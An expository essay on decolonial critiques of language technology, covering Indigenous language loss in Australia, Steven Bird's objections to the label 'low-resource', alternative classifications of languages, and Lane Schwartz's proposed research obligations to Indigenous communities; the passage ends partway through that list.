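# Decolonial critiques of language technology and the case for serving Indigenous communities first

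## Indigenous languages, colonial rule and how language technology is built

Language technology is software that processes human language, such as speech recognition, machine translation and chatbots. The research field behind it is natural language processing, or NLP. Since about 2020, a group of researchers, some of them Indigenous, has argued that people in this field treat Indigenous languages as raw data and repeat habits from colonial rule. Their criticism is "decolonial" in that they look for colonial hierarchies in present practice and ask whose interests it serves. Their first main claim is that the field's usual label for these languages, "low-resource", reflects a colonial view of them. Their second is that people who build technology for a language should answer to the community that speaks it, and that this community should benefit first.

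### Who is Indigenous, and how languages lose speakers

United Nations bodies use a list of criteria to identify Indigenous peoples, and none has adopted an official definition of "Indigenous". The first criteria are whether a person identifies as Indigenous and whether the community accepts that person as a member. *Who are Indigenous Peoples?* (2015), from the United Nations Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, also lists continuity with the societies that existed before colonisers or settlers came, strong ties to a territory, a distinct language and culture, and a non-dominant position in the wider society. The Māori of New Zealand, the Sámi of northern Europe, the Lakota, the Maya and the Inuit all meet these criteria. *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (Bird, 2020) cites a United Nations figure of 370 million Indigenous people worldwide. Steven Bird, who works at Charles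 Darwin University in northern Australia, is the most prominent decolonial critic of language technology.

The languages of these peoples differ greatly in how many speakers they have, so an argument that holds for some may well fail for others. Cooper, Heldreth and Hutchinson (2024), in *It's how you do things that matters*, count Zulu and Igbo, both of which have more than ten million speakers, among the Indigenous languages that large systems have begun to cover. In Australia's 2016 census, only nine traditional languages had more than 1,000 speakers.

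Languages often lose speakers even when the population isn't shrinking, a process linguists call language shift. Ethnologue's *Endangered Languages* describes how parents who know both a heritage language and a more dominant one begin to use only the dominant one with their children. The children may understand their grandparents but answer in the dominant language, and by the time they become parents they have little of the heritage language to pass on. This is why the Australian Office for the Arts' *National Indigenous Languages Report* (2020) treats transmission between generations as the most important measure of a language's strength. A language with two thousand elderly speakers can be in more danger than one with four hundred speakers of all ages.

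*Language Vitality and Endangerment*, a 2003 UNESCO expert paper, lists outside forces (military, economic, religious, cultural and educational subjugation) and a community's low opinion of its own language as reasons parents stop passing on their language. According to the paper, the low opinion often results from the outside forces, because people who connect their poor position in society with their culture may conclude that the language is not worth keeping.

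*Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity* (Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues, 2021) compared 51 possible predictors with the endangerment level of 6,511 languages, 37% of which it rated as threatened or worse. Languages in contact with many neighbouring languages were on average less endangered, presumably because people in such places grow up multilingual. Endangerment was higher where roads were denser and where people had more years of schooling. These are correlations, and the schooling figures are national averages, but the schooling result fits local studies in which children taught only in the dominant language use their own less.

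Bromham and colleagues expect the world to lose more than 1,500 languages by 2100 if nobody intervenes, far fewer than the 90% of languages that the UNESCO experts had estimated. Their best model explains only about a third of the variation in endangerment. They acknowledge that it cannot capture massacres, punishment for speaking a language, or the separation of children from their parents, so the evidence on these has to come from history.

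### The Australian case

Before British colonisation began in 1788, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people spoke more than 250 languages. Cooper and colleagues put the number now in use or under revival at just over 120. Their figure comes from a 2018–19 national survey, which, according to the Office for the Arts, gathered responses on 141 language varieties and found at least 123 in use or under revival. The count is a minimum because nobody responded for some languages with many known speakers, including Tiwi and Burarra.

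The Productivity Commission's *Socio-economic outcome area 16* (2026) reports a higher figure from a newer survey, with 177 languages in use in 2025–26. The increase does not show a recovery, because the new survey, which drew responses on 178 varieties, left communities entirely free to decide what counts as a separate language. Pitjantjatjara and Ngaanyatjarra speakers, for instance, understand each other but regard their languages as separate, so the new survey counts two languages where earlier ones sometimes counted one.

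The number of languages classed as "strong" rose from 14 to 45, but the surveyors had changed the test. The old test required fluent speakers in every age group, including all children. The new one combines five criteria, such as more than 1,000 speakers and near-daily use at home, at school and elsewhere, with some allowance for small communities. Brennan (2026), in *New data tracks strength and revival of First Nations languages*, also reports from the same survey that communities are working to revive at least 113 languages and that 24 languages have no speakers or users under the age of 20.

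Governments and churches directly contributed to the language losses. The Human Rights and Equal Opportunity Commission's *Bringing them Home* (1997) reports on a national inquiry into the forcible removal of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children from their families. The institutions that received the children did not let them use their languages. One woman told the inquiry that staff at a South Australian mission called hers "devil's language" and washed the children's mouths with soap. Missionaries in the Kimberley region still forbade Aboriginal languages in the 1960s, and according to the Office for the Arts, children were punished for speaking them as recently as 1980. Removal was especially destructive because parents could not teach their language to the children taken from them, and those children then grew up without it and could not pass it on.

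Schools also eroded Aboriginal languages, but more slowly. In *Language and Australian Aboriginal History*, the historian Laura Rademaker describes a Church Missionary Society mission among Anindilyakwa speakers on Groote Eylandt, an island off Australia's north coast. Commonwealth policy was that teachers should teach entirely in English. The 1950 syllabus for Aboriginal schools in the Northern Territory made English part of the purpose of almost every lesson, and by 1959 teachers had to report whether, how often and why they used Aboriginal words. The aim was to assimilate Aboriginal people into white society as English-speaking citizens. Arthur Capell, a linguist on the Society's Aborigines Committee, complained in 1964 that government policy "looks forward to the loss of Aboriginal languages".

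Yet children on Groote Eylandt still speak Anindilyakwa. The mission could never fill its teaching posts, so Anindilyakwa assistants worked in the classrooms and interpreted. Girls in the mission dormitories kept speaking the language among themselves. By the late 1960s the Society had changed its mind and was urging its missionaries to learn the language. Cooper and colleagues write that the Commonwealth forbade people to speak their languages in government and mission schools. That fairly describes the pressure, but Rademaker's archival work and interviews show that staff applied the hostile policy unevenly and that speakers found ways around it. Colonial rule explains much of the loss, but it does not by itself explain why one language survived and a neighbouring one did not.

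### How a recogniser or a translator learns

Engineers train a speech recogniser on recordings that somebody has already transcribed. Roughly, it goes like this:

1. The program converts a short stretch of sound into numbers that describe its pitch and loudness from moment to moment.
2. From those numbers it calculates how probable each possible piece of text is. At the start its guesses are close to random.
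3. A training procedure compares the guess with the human transcript and slightly changes the program's internal settings, called parameters, so that the correct text becomes more probable.
4. The procedure repeats this over the whole collection, many times.

If training goes well, the program can then transcribe new recordings, as long as they resemble those in the collection. Machine translation systems learn in the same way from sentences paired with their translations. The models behind chatbots need mainly plain text, and they are trained to predict the next word or piece of a word.

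Engineers need a large amount of language data because most words are rare. In an ordinary text, about half of the different words occur only once, and a program cannot learn much from one example. The需要 is greater for many languages of northern Australia, where a single word can express what English says in a phrase, so there are far more word forms and each one is rarer. Speech also varies with the speaker and the setting, so a recogniser trained on recordings of three elderly men in a quiet room will do badly with children outdoors. Engineers can manage with less data by first training a program on many languages and then adjusting it with a small amount of data from the language they want, but that data must be spelled consistently.

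The large collections of text come from newspapers, parliamentary records, subtitles and websites. People produce such texts when schools, offices and publishers use their language. On Groote Eylandt, sustained translation into Anindilyakwa began only after the mission changed its policy, and many of the translations were Christian texts. A bilingual school programme followed in the 1970s but soon stopped. Linguists then argued over the spelling for more than a decade, and one speaker told Rademaker that most of the school's books in the language ended up at the dump. An engineer looking for Anindilyakwa text today would find a shortage, partly because of the school policy of the 1950s.

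### Word error rate and "low-resource"

To find out how well a recogniser works, researchers run it on recordings that they kept out of the training data and compare its output with a careful human transcript. The usual score is the word error rate. It adds up the wrong words (substitutions, $S$), the missing words (deletions, $D$) and the added words (insertions, $I$), and divides by the number of words the speaker actually said ($N$):

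$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

If a person says 20 words and the machine gets 3 wrong, leaves out 1 and adds 1, it has made 5 errors in 20 words, an error rate of 25%. The rate can exceed 100% because a bad recogniser may add any number of words.

The score has some quirks that matter for small languages. It counts every word equally, so missing a "not" is no worse than missing an "um". One wrong ending makes the whole word count as an error, which penalises languages with long words. Scoring also requires an agreed written form and someone fluent enough to write the correct transcript. If that transcript has only 200 words, each mistake changes the score by half a percentage point, so small differences between two systems mean very little.

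According to Cooper and colleagues, NLP researchers call a language "low-resource" when there is too little data in it to train and evaluate statistical and machine-learning models. Many languages don't even have enough transcribed speech to measure a system's errors properly. The older term "under-resourced", which Bird traces to a 2003 paper by Steven Krauwer, means much the same thing, that the language lacks what engineers need to build speech and language technology.

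Strictly, "low-resource" describes a relation between a language and a set of methods. The label has no fixed threshold, and a language can leave the category when somebody invents a method that needs less data. It also doesn't depend on how many people speak the language. Cooper and colleagues give the example of Latin, which has hardly any living speakers but enough text for Google Translate. They prefer "under-served", partly because Bird objects that "low-resource" is colonial and Eurocentric.

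### The ideas the critics borrow

The term "colonial" in that objection draws on an established literature. The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano used "coloniality" to describe a hierarchy that outlived the colonial governments. It ranked peoples by race, and ranked their ways of producing knowledge, with Europe at the top. The Māori scholar Linda Tuhiwai Smith applied the point to universities, arguing in *Decolonizing Methodologies* (1999) that research was itself a colonial practice, in which outsiders collected and classified what Indigenous people knew and then spoke as the authorities on it.

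In 2018, the media and technology scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias gave the name "data colonialism" to companies' practice of taking records of everyday life as if they were a free natural resource, much as colonisers had taken land. Their idea covers anyone with a phone. The comparison with colonialism is an analogy for most phone users, but it is closer to literal history for Aboriginal languages, because engineers now want to record the children and grandchildren of people whom governments punished for speaking them.

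Computing researchers had taken up related ideas by 2010, when Lilly Irani and colleagues proposed "postcolonial computing", which asks designers to treat any design project as a meeting between cultures with unequal power. In 2012 Paul Dourish and Scott Mainwaring argued that research on ubiquitous computing, the spread of computers into everyday objects and places, had a "colonial impulse" because its practitioners assumed that knowledge flows outward from a few centres and holds everywhere. In 2020 Abeba Birhane described how Western technology firms gain control over social and economic life in Africa while presenting their software as a solution to local problems. The same year, Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac applied coloniality to AI as a whole. Their examples included low-paid data labelling and the testing of unfinished systems on poorer populations.

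Bird's paper, also from 2020, applied Smith's ideas and this computing work to speech and language technology. He also criticizes some of his own projects, writing that he had put capturing data ahead of local self-determination.

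## The argument that "low-resource" is a colonial label

Bird begins his 2020 paper with Language Technologies for All, a conference at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris in December 2019, as the United Nations' International Year of Indigenous Languages was ending. About 300 people attended. The European Language Resources Association (ELRA), which supplies language data to researchers, organised it in partnership with UNESCO. ELRA's *Language Technologies for All* describes a meeting for "all people and all languages", with a focus on Indigenous, "under-resourced" and endangered ones. The organisers wrote in the invitation that everyone should have language technology in their native language, and warned that people would use languages without it "less and less".

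Bird opens his paper with a passage from the second-day keynote by Lorna Williams, a Lil'wat educator from British Columbia. She said that so many courses and guidelines follow the lines of a colonising language that her people have to work out how to speak, teach and maintain their own languages "from our ways, from our perspective, from our point of view". Bird takes this as a rebuff to the enthusiasm for technology that Williams had listened to for two days, since she did not tell her community to go along with it.

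The rest of the speech is friendlier to technology than that passage suggests. The Wellness Almanac's *Dr Lorna Wanosts’a7 Williams delivers the keynote speech in Paris* (2019) transcribes long extracts. In them, Williams doubts that today's technologies can work in her people's favour, because they rest on western ideas. But she also recalls hearing her ancestors' songs and stories on wax cylinders, and hopes that technology might reach the 60,000 students in British Columbia who live away from their languages' homelands. She says "work with us" to the engineers in the room.

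Her conference paper, *Wa7 szum’in’stum’ ti nqweleutenlhkalha Technology Help and Hindrance in Indigenous Language Revitalization* (Williams, 2019), similarly warns of "a new colonial era" and then explains how her community came to type its language. They designed their spelling around the typewriter, and someone scraped letters off an IBM type ball to make room for theirs. Computers then made typing the language impossible again, until two 17-year-olds, one in Ontario and one in Australia, worked out how to build keyboards for it.

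Williams does not object to "low-resource" anywhere in that paper. In Paris she rejected the words "extinct" and "endangered" because they imply that nobody can do anything about the state of a language. She does report shortages, though more of money, trained people and internet connections than of data. Her account therefore strongly supports the view that Indigenous people should set the aims of this work, but it gives weaker support to the view that the label itself is colonial, which is mostly Bird's.

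### The argument in steps

Bird (2022), in *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios*, extended the case he had made two years earlier. Across the two papers it runs roughly like this:

1. "Low-resource", "under-resourced" and similar labels put every language on one scale, the amount of machine-readable data in it.
2. On that scale English and a few other languages are the norm, and every other language falls short of it by some amount.
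3. For perhaps 90% of languages, falling short in this way is not a real lack. People mainly speak these languages and don't write them, the languages belong to particular places, and their speakers often use other languages for the things engineers want to automate.
4. It is Eurocentric, and so colonial, to take the western way of having a language as normal, to see other languages as deficient, and to cast outside experts as the rescuers.
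5. The labels therefore express a colonial view. Researchers who work from them collect data and build standard tools when they should be finding out what the speakers want.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. If speakers of a language want to dictate messages in it and can't, they are missing something, and saying so is not colonial. The 90% figure is Bird's estimate, not a count.

### "Zero resource", "gold data" and "unwritten languages"

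Bird's 2020 paper criticises three phrases, one of which is "zero resource". Researchers in this area try to build speech systems from raw recordings, without a dictionary, a list of the language's sounds or any transcripts. Bird retells a case from a 2018 paper by the linguist Alexis Michaud and colleagues, in which a speech scientist asked a field linguist for recordings of sentences with translations into other languages. The scientist wanted a program to work out the sounds, words and pronunciations as if nobody knew anything about the language. The linguist already had transcriptions, a dictionary and an inventory of the sounds, but the scientist didn't need them. Michaud and colleagues remark that, for a computer scientist, this problem was more interesting than making a good speech recogniser.

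Bird objects that the ignorance is a pretence. He argues that after centuries of colonisation, missions and fieldwork, outsiders have identified and classified every language. There is always a word list, linguists have studied related languages, and there may well be speakers to ask. An engineer could therefore use whatever already exists, as an adult learner does, rather than discover the language from nothing as an infant has to.

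This is the most persuasive of his three criticisms, because "zero" describes a condition that the researchers chose. They can reply that they chose it to find out what a machine can learn without help. Bird accepts the phrase for research on how children acquire language, but objects to it as a description of a community's language. The usage has continued despite his objection. *Oral to Web* (2026), a paper on the minority languages of Bangladesh, has "Zero Resource" in its full title.

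Engineers call data "gold" when they treat it as the correct answer for training and scoring a system. They typically want a recording of one person speaking in a quiet place and a transcript with every word in order. Bird argues that the word "gold" hides how people make such transcripts. Transcribers have to interpret what they hear, and the demand for completeness creates a workload he calls "monumental and menial". Speakers may also prefer to leave behind a good version of the story, without their hesitations and mistakes. English transcripts raise the same problems, but in a language with a few thousand speakers, a handful of people have to do the work, and they may never have wanted the transcripts.

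The third term he criticizes is "unwritten languages". In the 2020 paper he prefers "oral vernacular", because "unwritten" names a language after something it lacks and so implies that someone should supply it with text. He draws on Robert Moore, who argued in 2006 that people who talk about endangered languages credit writing with the power to save a language from oblivion. Williams gives some support to his objection, writing that some Indigenous peoples refuse to write their languages because writing changes both the language and people's relationships. But each of British Columbia's 34 Indigenous languages now has a spelling system, and she helped create the one for hers. Whether "unwritten" describes a problem depends on whether the speakers want to write their language.

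### "Poverty-conscious language technology"

In 2022 Bird called these habits "poverty-conscious language technology", meaning the practice of reducing a complicated social and political situation to missing data and then favouring whatever solution supplies the data. He lists five beliefs that go with it.

The first is efficiency. LORELEI, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, sought methods that would work for any language without being tailored to it, and its publicity promised a tool kit for all 7,000 languages. The second is language equality, the belief that all languages equally deserve technology. The third is "technologisation", by which Bird means treating the computer as a neutral tool and technologists as the people who will empower everyone else. The fourth is "scriptism", the linguist Roy Harris's term for the belief that writing is a better form of language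 than speech. The last is a preference for general-purpose solutions, which Bird illustrates with the speech scientist who wanted only recordings and translations.

Some items on Bird's list are easier to condemn than others. Scriptism is a real prejudice, and it does harm where people pass on knowledge by speaking. Efficiency is harder to condemn, since a community with little money gains if it can reuse a tool built for its neighbours. Bird includes language equality, which looks like the opposite of a colonial belief, because in practice it tends to mean giving every language the same products, first designed for languages like English. That is a fair criticism of how people pursue equality, but it doesn't show that the aim is wrong.

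He argues that the five beliefs rest on some mistaken assumptions: that people live their lives in one language, that written culture is the normal kind, and that speakers of threatened languages are helpless victims. The first assumption matters most to his argument. At least half of the world's people speak more than one language, and they use them for different purposes. Someone who already writes to a government office in English may have no use for a machine that translates the office's letters into the language she speaks with her grandmother.

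### One scale or several kinds of language

Bird then draws two pictures of the world's languages. The first, the central-peripheral model, represents what he takes to be the thinking of most of his colleagues:

1. In the middle are languages with abundant data, such as English, Spanish, Mandarin and Arabic.
2. Around them are standardised languages with less data, such as Irish and Zulu, whose speakers want language technology and are finding the money or political support to create the data.
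3. A dotted circle encloses both groups. Bird calls it the "resource horizon", and languages inside it belong to the global information society.
4. Outside it are languages without a written standard, from "under-resourced" ones near the line to "acutely under-resourced" ones further out.

In this picture, every language outside the centre has the same problem to varying degrees, and the engineers' task is to push the dotted circle outwards.

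The best-known ranking of this kind appeared in the same year as Bird's first paper. Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, counted two things for each language. One was the number of labelled datasets (collections in which people have added translations, transcripts or other correct answers) in two large catalogues. The other was the number of Wikipedia pages, as a stand-in for plain text. They sorted 2,485 languages into six classes:

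| Class | Name | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Winners | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish, Japanese |
| 4 | Underdogs | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Dutch, Korean |
| 3 | Rising Stars | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew, Afrikaans |
| 2 | Hopefuls | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Irish, Lao |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | 222 | 1.0 billion | Cherokee, Navajo, Bhojpuri |
| 0 | Left-Behinds | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Warlpiri, Dahalo |

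Joshi and colleagues describe the languages as runners in a "race". They write that the Hopefuls "fight on with their gasping breath" and that lifting up the Left-Behinds, which include Warlpiri, a language of central Australia, is "probably impossible". They were trying to help. They criticized the field for ignoring most languages and wanted it to change so that none was left behind. But their ranking closely fits Bird's description, with a norm at the top, degrees of failure below it, and an appeal to researchers to come to the rescue.

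Researchers still use the classes. *OpenBibleTTS* (2026), a collection of speech data, gives a class for nearly all of its 37 languages. *BYOL* (2026) calls the ranking foundational but out of date, and replaces it with tiers based on how many words of web text a language has. Its lowest tier, "extreme-low-resource", covers languages with up to five million words. The new tiers use more recent figures but still rank languages only by amount of data.

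Bird's own picture, the multipolar model, also has standardised languages in the middle. Around them he draws regions, which anthropologists call culture areas. Each region contains many local languages, whose speakers share a landscape, a way of life and a long history of contact, so they can translate among themselves fairly easily. A contact language such as Aboriginal English links the region to the centre. He illustrates this with an emergency message. A machine might translate it from French into English, after which people in the region restate it in their contact language and others interpret it into the local languages. On this picture, the absence of a machine translator for each local language leaves no gap in the chain, because people already do that part. (Bird goes on to propose that engineers work on contact languages.)

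Bird doesn't assign each language permanently to one group. Hawaiian, Quechua and Nahuatl speakers live in New York, and schools and publishers can turn a local language into a standardised one, as they have with Zulu and Haitian Creole. He asks what people do with a language, which can't be determined from how much data exists for it.

### Four languages, sorted twice

Bird cites the Canadian researcher Roland Kuhn, who called it "ridiculous" to use the same term for Tamil and Cree. The difference between the two ways of sorting languages becomes clearer if we add Latin and Kunwinjku, the language of the Arnhem Land community where Bird works.

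| Language | Speakers | Sorted by data | Sorted by function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | Hardly any | Enough text for Google Translate | A written standard that no community speaks at home |
| Tamil | 75 million | Middling, though ratings differ | Standardised, with a literature going back thousands of years |
| Cree | 75,000 | Few written texts | Mainly local |
| Kunwinjku | About 2,000 | Very little | Local, in a region with contact languages |

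Latin and Tamil have similar amounts of data, Cree has much less, and Kunwinjku has the least. An engineer who looked only at these amounts would conclude that Cree and Kunwinjku need more text, as Tamil did some years ago.

Latin and Tamil serve very different functions. Tens of millions of people read and write Tamil and would use better software in it, while nobody needs Latin software for everyday tasks. For Cree, more text might not help with what speakers want. Kuhn reported that, apart from the Inuit, the Indigenous communities his team had spoken with showed little interest in machine translation between their ancestral languages and English or French, and were more interested in tools for learning and using their languages. The single scale leaves out whether children speak the language, whether its speakers write it, what other languages they know, and what they want to do with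 it.

Sorting languages by function groups Cree with Kunwinjku, although Cree has nearly forty times as many speakers and could support far more teachers and books. Some languages also don't fit the functional categories well. *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (Hämäläinen, 2021) describes a visit to speakers of Skolt Sami, an Indigenous language of northern Europe with about 300 native speakers. Skolt Sami has a large digital dictionary, software that analyses its word forms, and an official body that recommends spellings and new terms. Professional interpreters provided live translation from it into Finnish at a cultural event. By size it resembles a local language, but people use it in ways that Bird associates with standardised ones.

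Ndebele, a language of South Africa and Zimbabwe, is the reverse case. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (Keet and Khumalo, 2023) reports that it has about 3.7 million first-language speakers, newspapers and television news. Yet an annotated collection of Ndebele text listed in the paper has only 41,013 words, fewer than most novels. A language's number of speakers, amount of data and uses can vary separately, so a planner needs to know all three.

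### Which terms Bird would keep

Bird would keep "low-resource" and "under-resourced" for languages, such as Irish and Zulu, that are standardised or have a realistic prospect of becoming so, and where people are trying to build the missing data. He would retire "acutely under-resourced", as well as "zero resource" except in research on how children learn to speak. He avoids "high-resource" for languages like English because it treats a stock of technological goods as a merit of the language. For the remaining distinctions he uses "standardised", "local" and "contact", and he suggests that "local" might also replace "heritage", "indigenous", "endangered", "threatened" and "unwritten". The "high-resource scenarios" in his title include local languages, which are rich in their speakers' knowledge.

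*Stop Calling Languages "Low-Resource"* (2026), a Change.org petition, goes further and calls on journals, conferences, universities, companies and funding agencies to drop the term completely. It has 49 signatures, so it is evidence of some critics' views but not of a movement.

Together, these critics claim that the label is imprecise, that it demeans the languages and their speakers, and that it misdirects research. People often conflate these claims, but they need different evidence.

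### Imprecision

There is strong evidence that the label is imprecise. Hämäläinen found papers that called tasks "low-resourced" for Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Japanese, Dutch and Finnish. Hämäläinen, who is Finnish, points out that a Finnish speaker can go from preschool to a doctorate in Finnish and watch Finnish films and television. In his view, researchers sometimes use the word to make a mediocre paper look more interesting.

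The confusion extends to the rankings, which disagree about Tamil. *Aya Dataset* (2024) rated it "mid", while *From LLM to NMT* (2024) rated it "low". *IndicTrans2* (2023) puts it in class 4 and *OpenBibleTTS* in class 3, although both cite the six classes of Joshi and colleagues. The underlying counts are also incomplete. Keet and Khumalo found that the ranking listed Mboshi, a language of the Republic of the Congo, under only one spelling, so a search for papers would have missed at least one that used another. Thousands of other languages are missing from the ranking.

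Criticizing the label as vague doesn't require a view about colonialism. *The Zeno's Paradox of `Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) recommends that researchers name the resource a language lacks. For large languages, Hämäläinen advises researchers to stop complaining about the lack of data and collect it, which is nearly the opposite of Bird's advice. He thinks the label is too generous for endangered languages, since it groups languages that have almost no resources with Finnish. People can therefore agree that the label is vague but disagree about what to do.

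### A count of data and a judgement of worth

It is less clear that the label demeans anyone. Saying that a town has few hospitals does not insult its residents, and counting a language's texts seems equally harmless. Keet and Khumalo, who work in South Africa, argue that "low-resource" sounds like a permanent property of the language itself, while "low-resourced" describes a state that a language can leave, as Arabic has done. In their view, "under-resourced" adds a negative judgement and an unstated benchmark. "Resource-scarce" means that supply falls short of demand, so it does not apply to languages for which nobody has asked for tools. They settle on "low-resourced" as the neutral term.

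Bird could accept that a count carries no judgement and still object to how people use it. He objects that the field treats the amount of data as the main fact about a language and then describes the language as a failure. The "gasping breath" of the Hopefuls is a good example. But the classes can be reported without those names. *OpenBibleTTS* gives only the class numbers, and a reader learns the same facts from them. Insulting wording in one paper doesn't prove that the measure itself is insulting. Bird also offers no survey of how speakers hear the term, which would be the most direct evidence.

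The charge that the label is colonial, as well as rude, raises a question about its history. Its origin isn't especially colonial, and an idea with a bad origin can still be correct. The Krauwer paper behind "under-resourced" set out a minimum kit of data and tools for research on a language. Papers have also applied the label to Dutch and Japanese, the languages of two former colonial powers. Like Finnish, they are not English, which suggests that the norm behind the label is English rather than European languages in general.

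Bird's argument can still hold, because it concerns what researchers do now, not where the word came from. In *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models*, Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues (2024) argue that colonial history helps explain why certain languages have so little data. Many former colonies kept English or French for courts, schools and government, which held back writing in other languages much as the mission's English-only schooling did on Groote Eylandt. Colonial borders also split language communities, such as the Hausa of Nigeria and Niger. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) adds that the label presents African and Asian languages as deficient and lets researchers avoid asking why nobody built digital infrastructure for them.

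This causal argument is sound, but it can also be used to defend the term. If colonial governments helped create the shortage, then a term that describes the shortage also describes part of the damage. An accurate count of missing schoolbooks, for example, can support a demand for schoolbooks. The term becomes misleading when people treat the shortage as natural, and a sentence or two on its causes would correct that.

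Bird sees the demand for standard resources as reflecting a European norm, but for Keet and Khumalo, one such resource, the monolingual dictionary, may be an answer to colonial contempt. Colonisers assumed that people they thought primitive could not have complete languages. A dictionary that explains a language's words in that language can therefore be a statement that the language's speakers are as fully human as everyone else.

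### Whether dropping the label would hide a shortage

South Africa's constitution commits the government to "parity of esteem" among the official languages. Keet and Khumalo want officials to be able to check whether the government is meeting this commitment and to direct scarce money accordingly. They sort languages into five levels using 11 features, including written grammars, collections of text, funding, education, government policy, and the number of teachers and researchers. They place Ndebele at the lowest level, partly because they estimate that fewer than a hundred researchers actively work on it.

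Their account also shows that the shortage goes beyond data. Developers built Zulu spellcheckers in the 2000s but never released the software or its code. Another spellchecker, made for OpenOffice, stopped working in the early 2010s. New ones followed in 2016 and 2022. Where funding is short and volunteers lose interest, people keep rebuilding the same tool from scratch.

This objection is stronger against the petition than against Bird, who would keep "low-resource" for Zulu and similar languages, so a campaigner for Ndebele would lose nothing under his proposal. The petition's defenders could reply that it asks for more exact descriptions of the shortage, which would make funding claims clearer.

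Bird's proposal carries more risk for small languages, because someone has to decide which ones have a "realistic prospect" of standardisation. If a funding agency decides that a language is local, it may also decide that its speakers need no software. Williams's community had a shortage in the ordinary sense when computers could not display its letters. *Language Technologies FOR ALL*, an attendee's account of a later conference in the same series, reports that a speaker asked the audience to imagine a phone that could not display their language or let them type it. The attendee writes that more than a billion people live with this every day. Bird points out that speakers of local languages already use contact languages for many of these purposes. That is a good answer where they are content to do so, but not where they have to switch because their phones do not support their own language.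 The safest rule would be to let speakers decide whether they have a shortage, and most of Bird's other recommendations support that approach.

### The faults of "under-served", "local" and other replacements

Cooper and colleagues use "under-served" to allow that a language may be complete in its own way even though the usual NLP tools don't work for it. The term places the fault with the people who make the technology rather than with the language, which is an improvement. But "under" still implies a comparison, and Keet and Khumalo's question about what "under-resourced" languages are being compared with applies here too. The term also suggests that the speakers want the service. A community that has chosen not to write its language isn't under-served by the lack of a spellchecker. The best defence of the term is that researchers can test it by asking the people concerned what they want,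 which they can't learn from a count of Wikipedia pages.

"Local" doesn't suggest a shortage, but it has other problems, some of which Bird admits. It makes languages sound like separate, uniform things with clear borders, when speech often changes gradually from one community to the next. It also suits people who live on their ancestral land better than those who don't, such as Williams's 60,000 students. Using "local" in place of "indigenous", as Bird would, raises another problem. The United Nations declaration he relies on for the right to self-determination gives that right to Indigenous peoples, so a community that described its language only as local would be giving up a word with political and legal force. Bird can reply that "local" describes a language and "Indigenous" a people, so a writer can use both, which is probably better.

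*How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), uses the term "digitally disadvantaged languages". The term makes clear that the disadvantage is digital, though it still implies that digital use is the standard. The petition suggests phrases such as "annotation-limited environments" and "digitally occluded communicative systems". The first is precise in the right setting, but few speakers would recognise the second as a description of their language.

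Some researchers have added a second measurement instead of changing the name. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) groups languages by number of speakers and by vitality, meaning how securely they are used and passed on. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* compares vitality with online presence, and puts 27% of languages in a group it calls "Invisible Giants", which are widely spoken but hardly exist online. Two measurements can separate Tamil from Latin, which a single scale of data can't do. They don't show whether the speakers of an "Invisible Giant" want it to have a larger online presence or are satisfied with using another language online.

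### Whether the label misdirects research

Bird's most important claim in practice is that thinking of a language as short of data leads researchers to collect data and overlook what its speakers care about. LORELEI and the speech scientist who ignored the dictionary both fit this description. If the claim is right, better terms for these languages should lead to better projects.

The label may not have so much influence, since some researchers use it and still ask the questions Bird wants them to ask. Keet and Khumalo use "low-resourced" throughout and spend most of their paper on teachers, funding, universities and language policy. *Addressing Historical and Contemporary Inequalities in Low-Resource Languages* draws on interviews with ten scholars and practitioners to study Serbian, and it calls for research into the historical and institutional conditions behind the shortage of resources.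 These examples show that the label doesn't dictate what researchers look at, though they don't show that it is harmless.

The label and the habit may also both come from what conferences and funders reward. An engineer can publish a method for a hundred languages at a leading conference more easily than a tool that took three years to build for a single school. Hämäläinen writes that work on endangered languages is practical and seldom sets a new benchmark record, and that the larger conferences are reluctant to accept it. Researchers therefore have good reason to ask a linguist for clean recordings and leave out the speakers, whatever the paper calls their language. If the label and the habit do share this cause, changing the incentives would do more for speakers than changing the label.

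## The argument for putting Indigenous communities first

Better names for languages or better incentives at conferences would not settle who should benefit from the work. Cooper and colleagues start from the premise that technology for Indigenous languages "should primarily serve Indigenous communities". They write that if NLP researchers accept this, the field has to answer to those communities, benefit them, and give priority to their values and their experience of language projects.

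The premise concerns only technology for Indigenous languages, so the comparison is between the speakers of such a language and everyone else who might gain from work on it, such as researchers who want publications or companies that want customers. A funder couldn't use it directly to choose between spending money on Kunwinjku and on Tamil. The word "primarily" also allows other people to benefit. For example, a linguist may publish a paper from a project that makes a school dictionary, as long as the paper doesn't delay the dictionary.

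Cooper and colleagues describe a conflict between partner communities, which want work that is useful locally, and the research community, which rewards methods that work across many languages. They mostly assume rather than argue that the partner communities' needs should come first. The reasons for that premise come largely from Lane Schwartz, an American computational linguist, and from a United Nations declaration.

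### Schwartz's four obligations

Schwartz (2022), in *Primum Non Nocere* (Latin for "above all, do no harm"), addressed the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional body for NLP. His own research includes software for Yupik, an Alaska Native language. Besides counting how rarely the field's papers mention Indigenous languages, he asked the association to adopt an ethics policy with at least four obligations:

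1. Cognizance means that researchers learn the history of colonisation, the part that researchers played in it, and how the community they hope to work with thinks about knowledge. In practice, a senior researcher teaches this to each student who first shows an interest in Indigenous data. People who organise shared tasks, in which many teams compete on the same data, do the same before they add Indigenous languages.
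2. Beneficence means that the work benefits the community in ways the community itself recognises. Researchers ask its governing bodies for their priorities, take on those that fall within their expertise, and deliver something concrete that the community requested.
3. Accountability means that researchers build a relationship with those bodies before the project begins, then report to them regularly and answer for progress towards agreed goals.
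4. Non-maleficence means that researchers examine the possible harms well before they start, and stay away if they can't do the work without causing harm.

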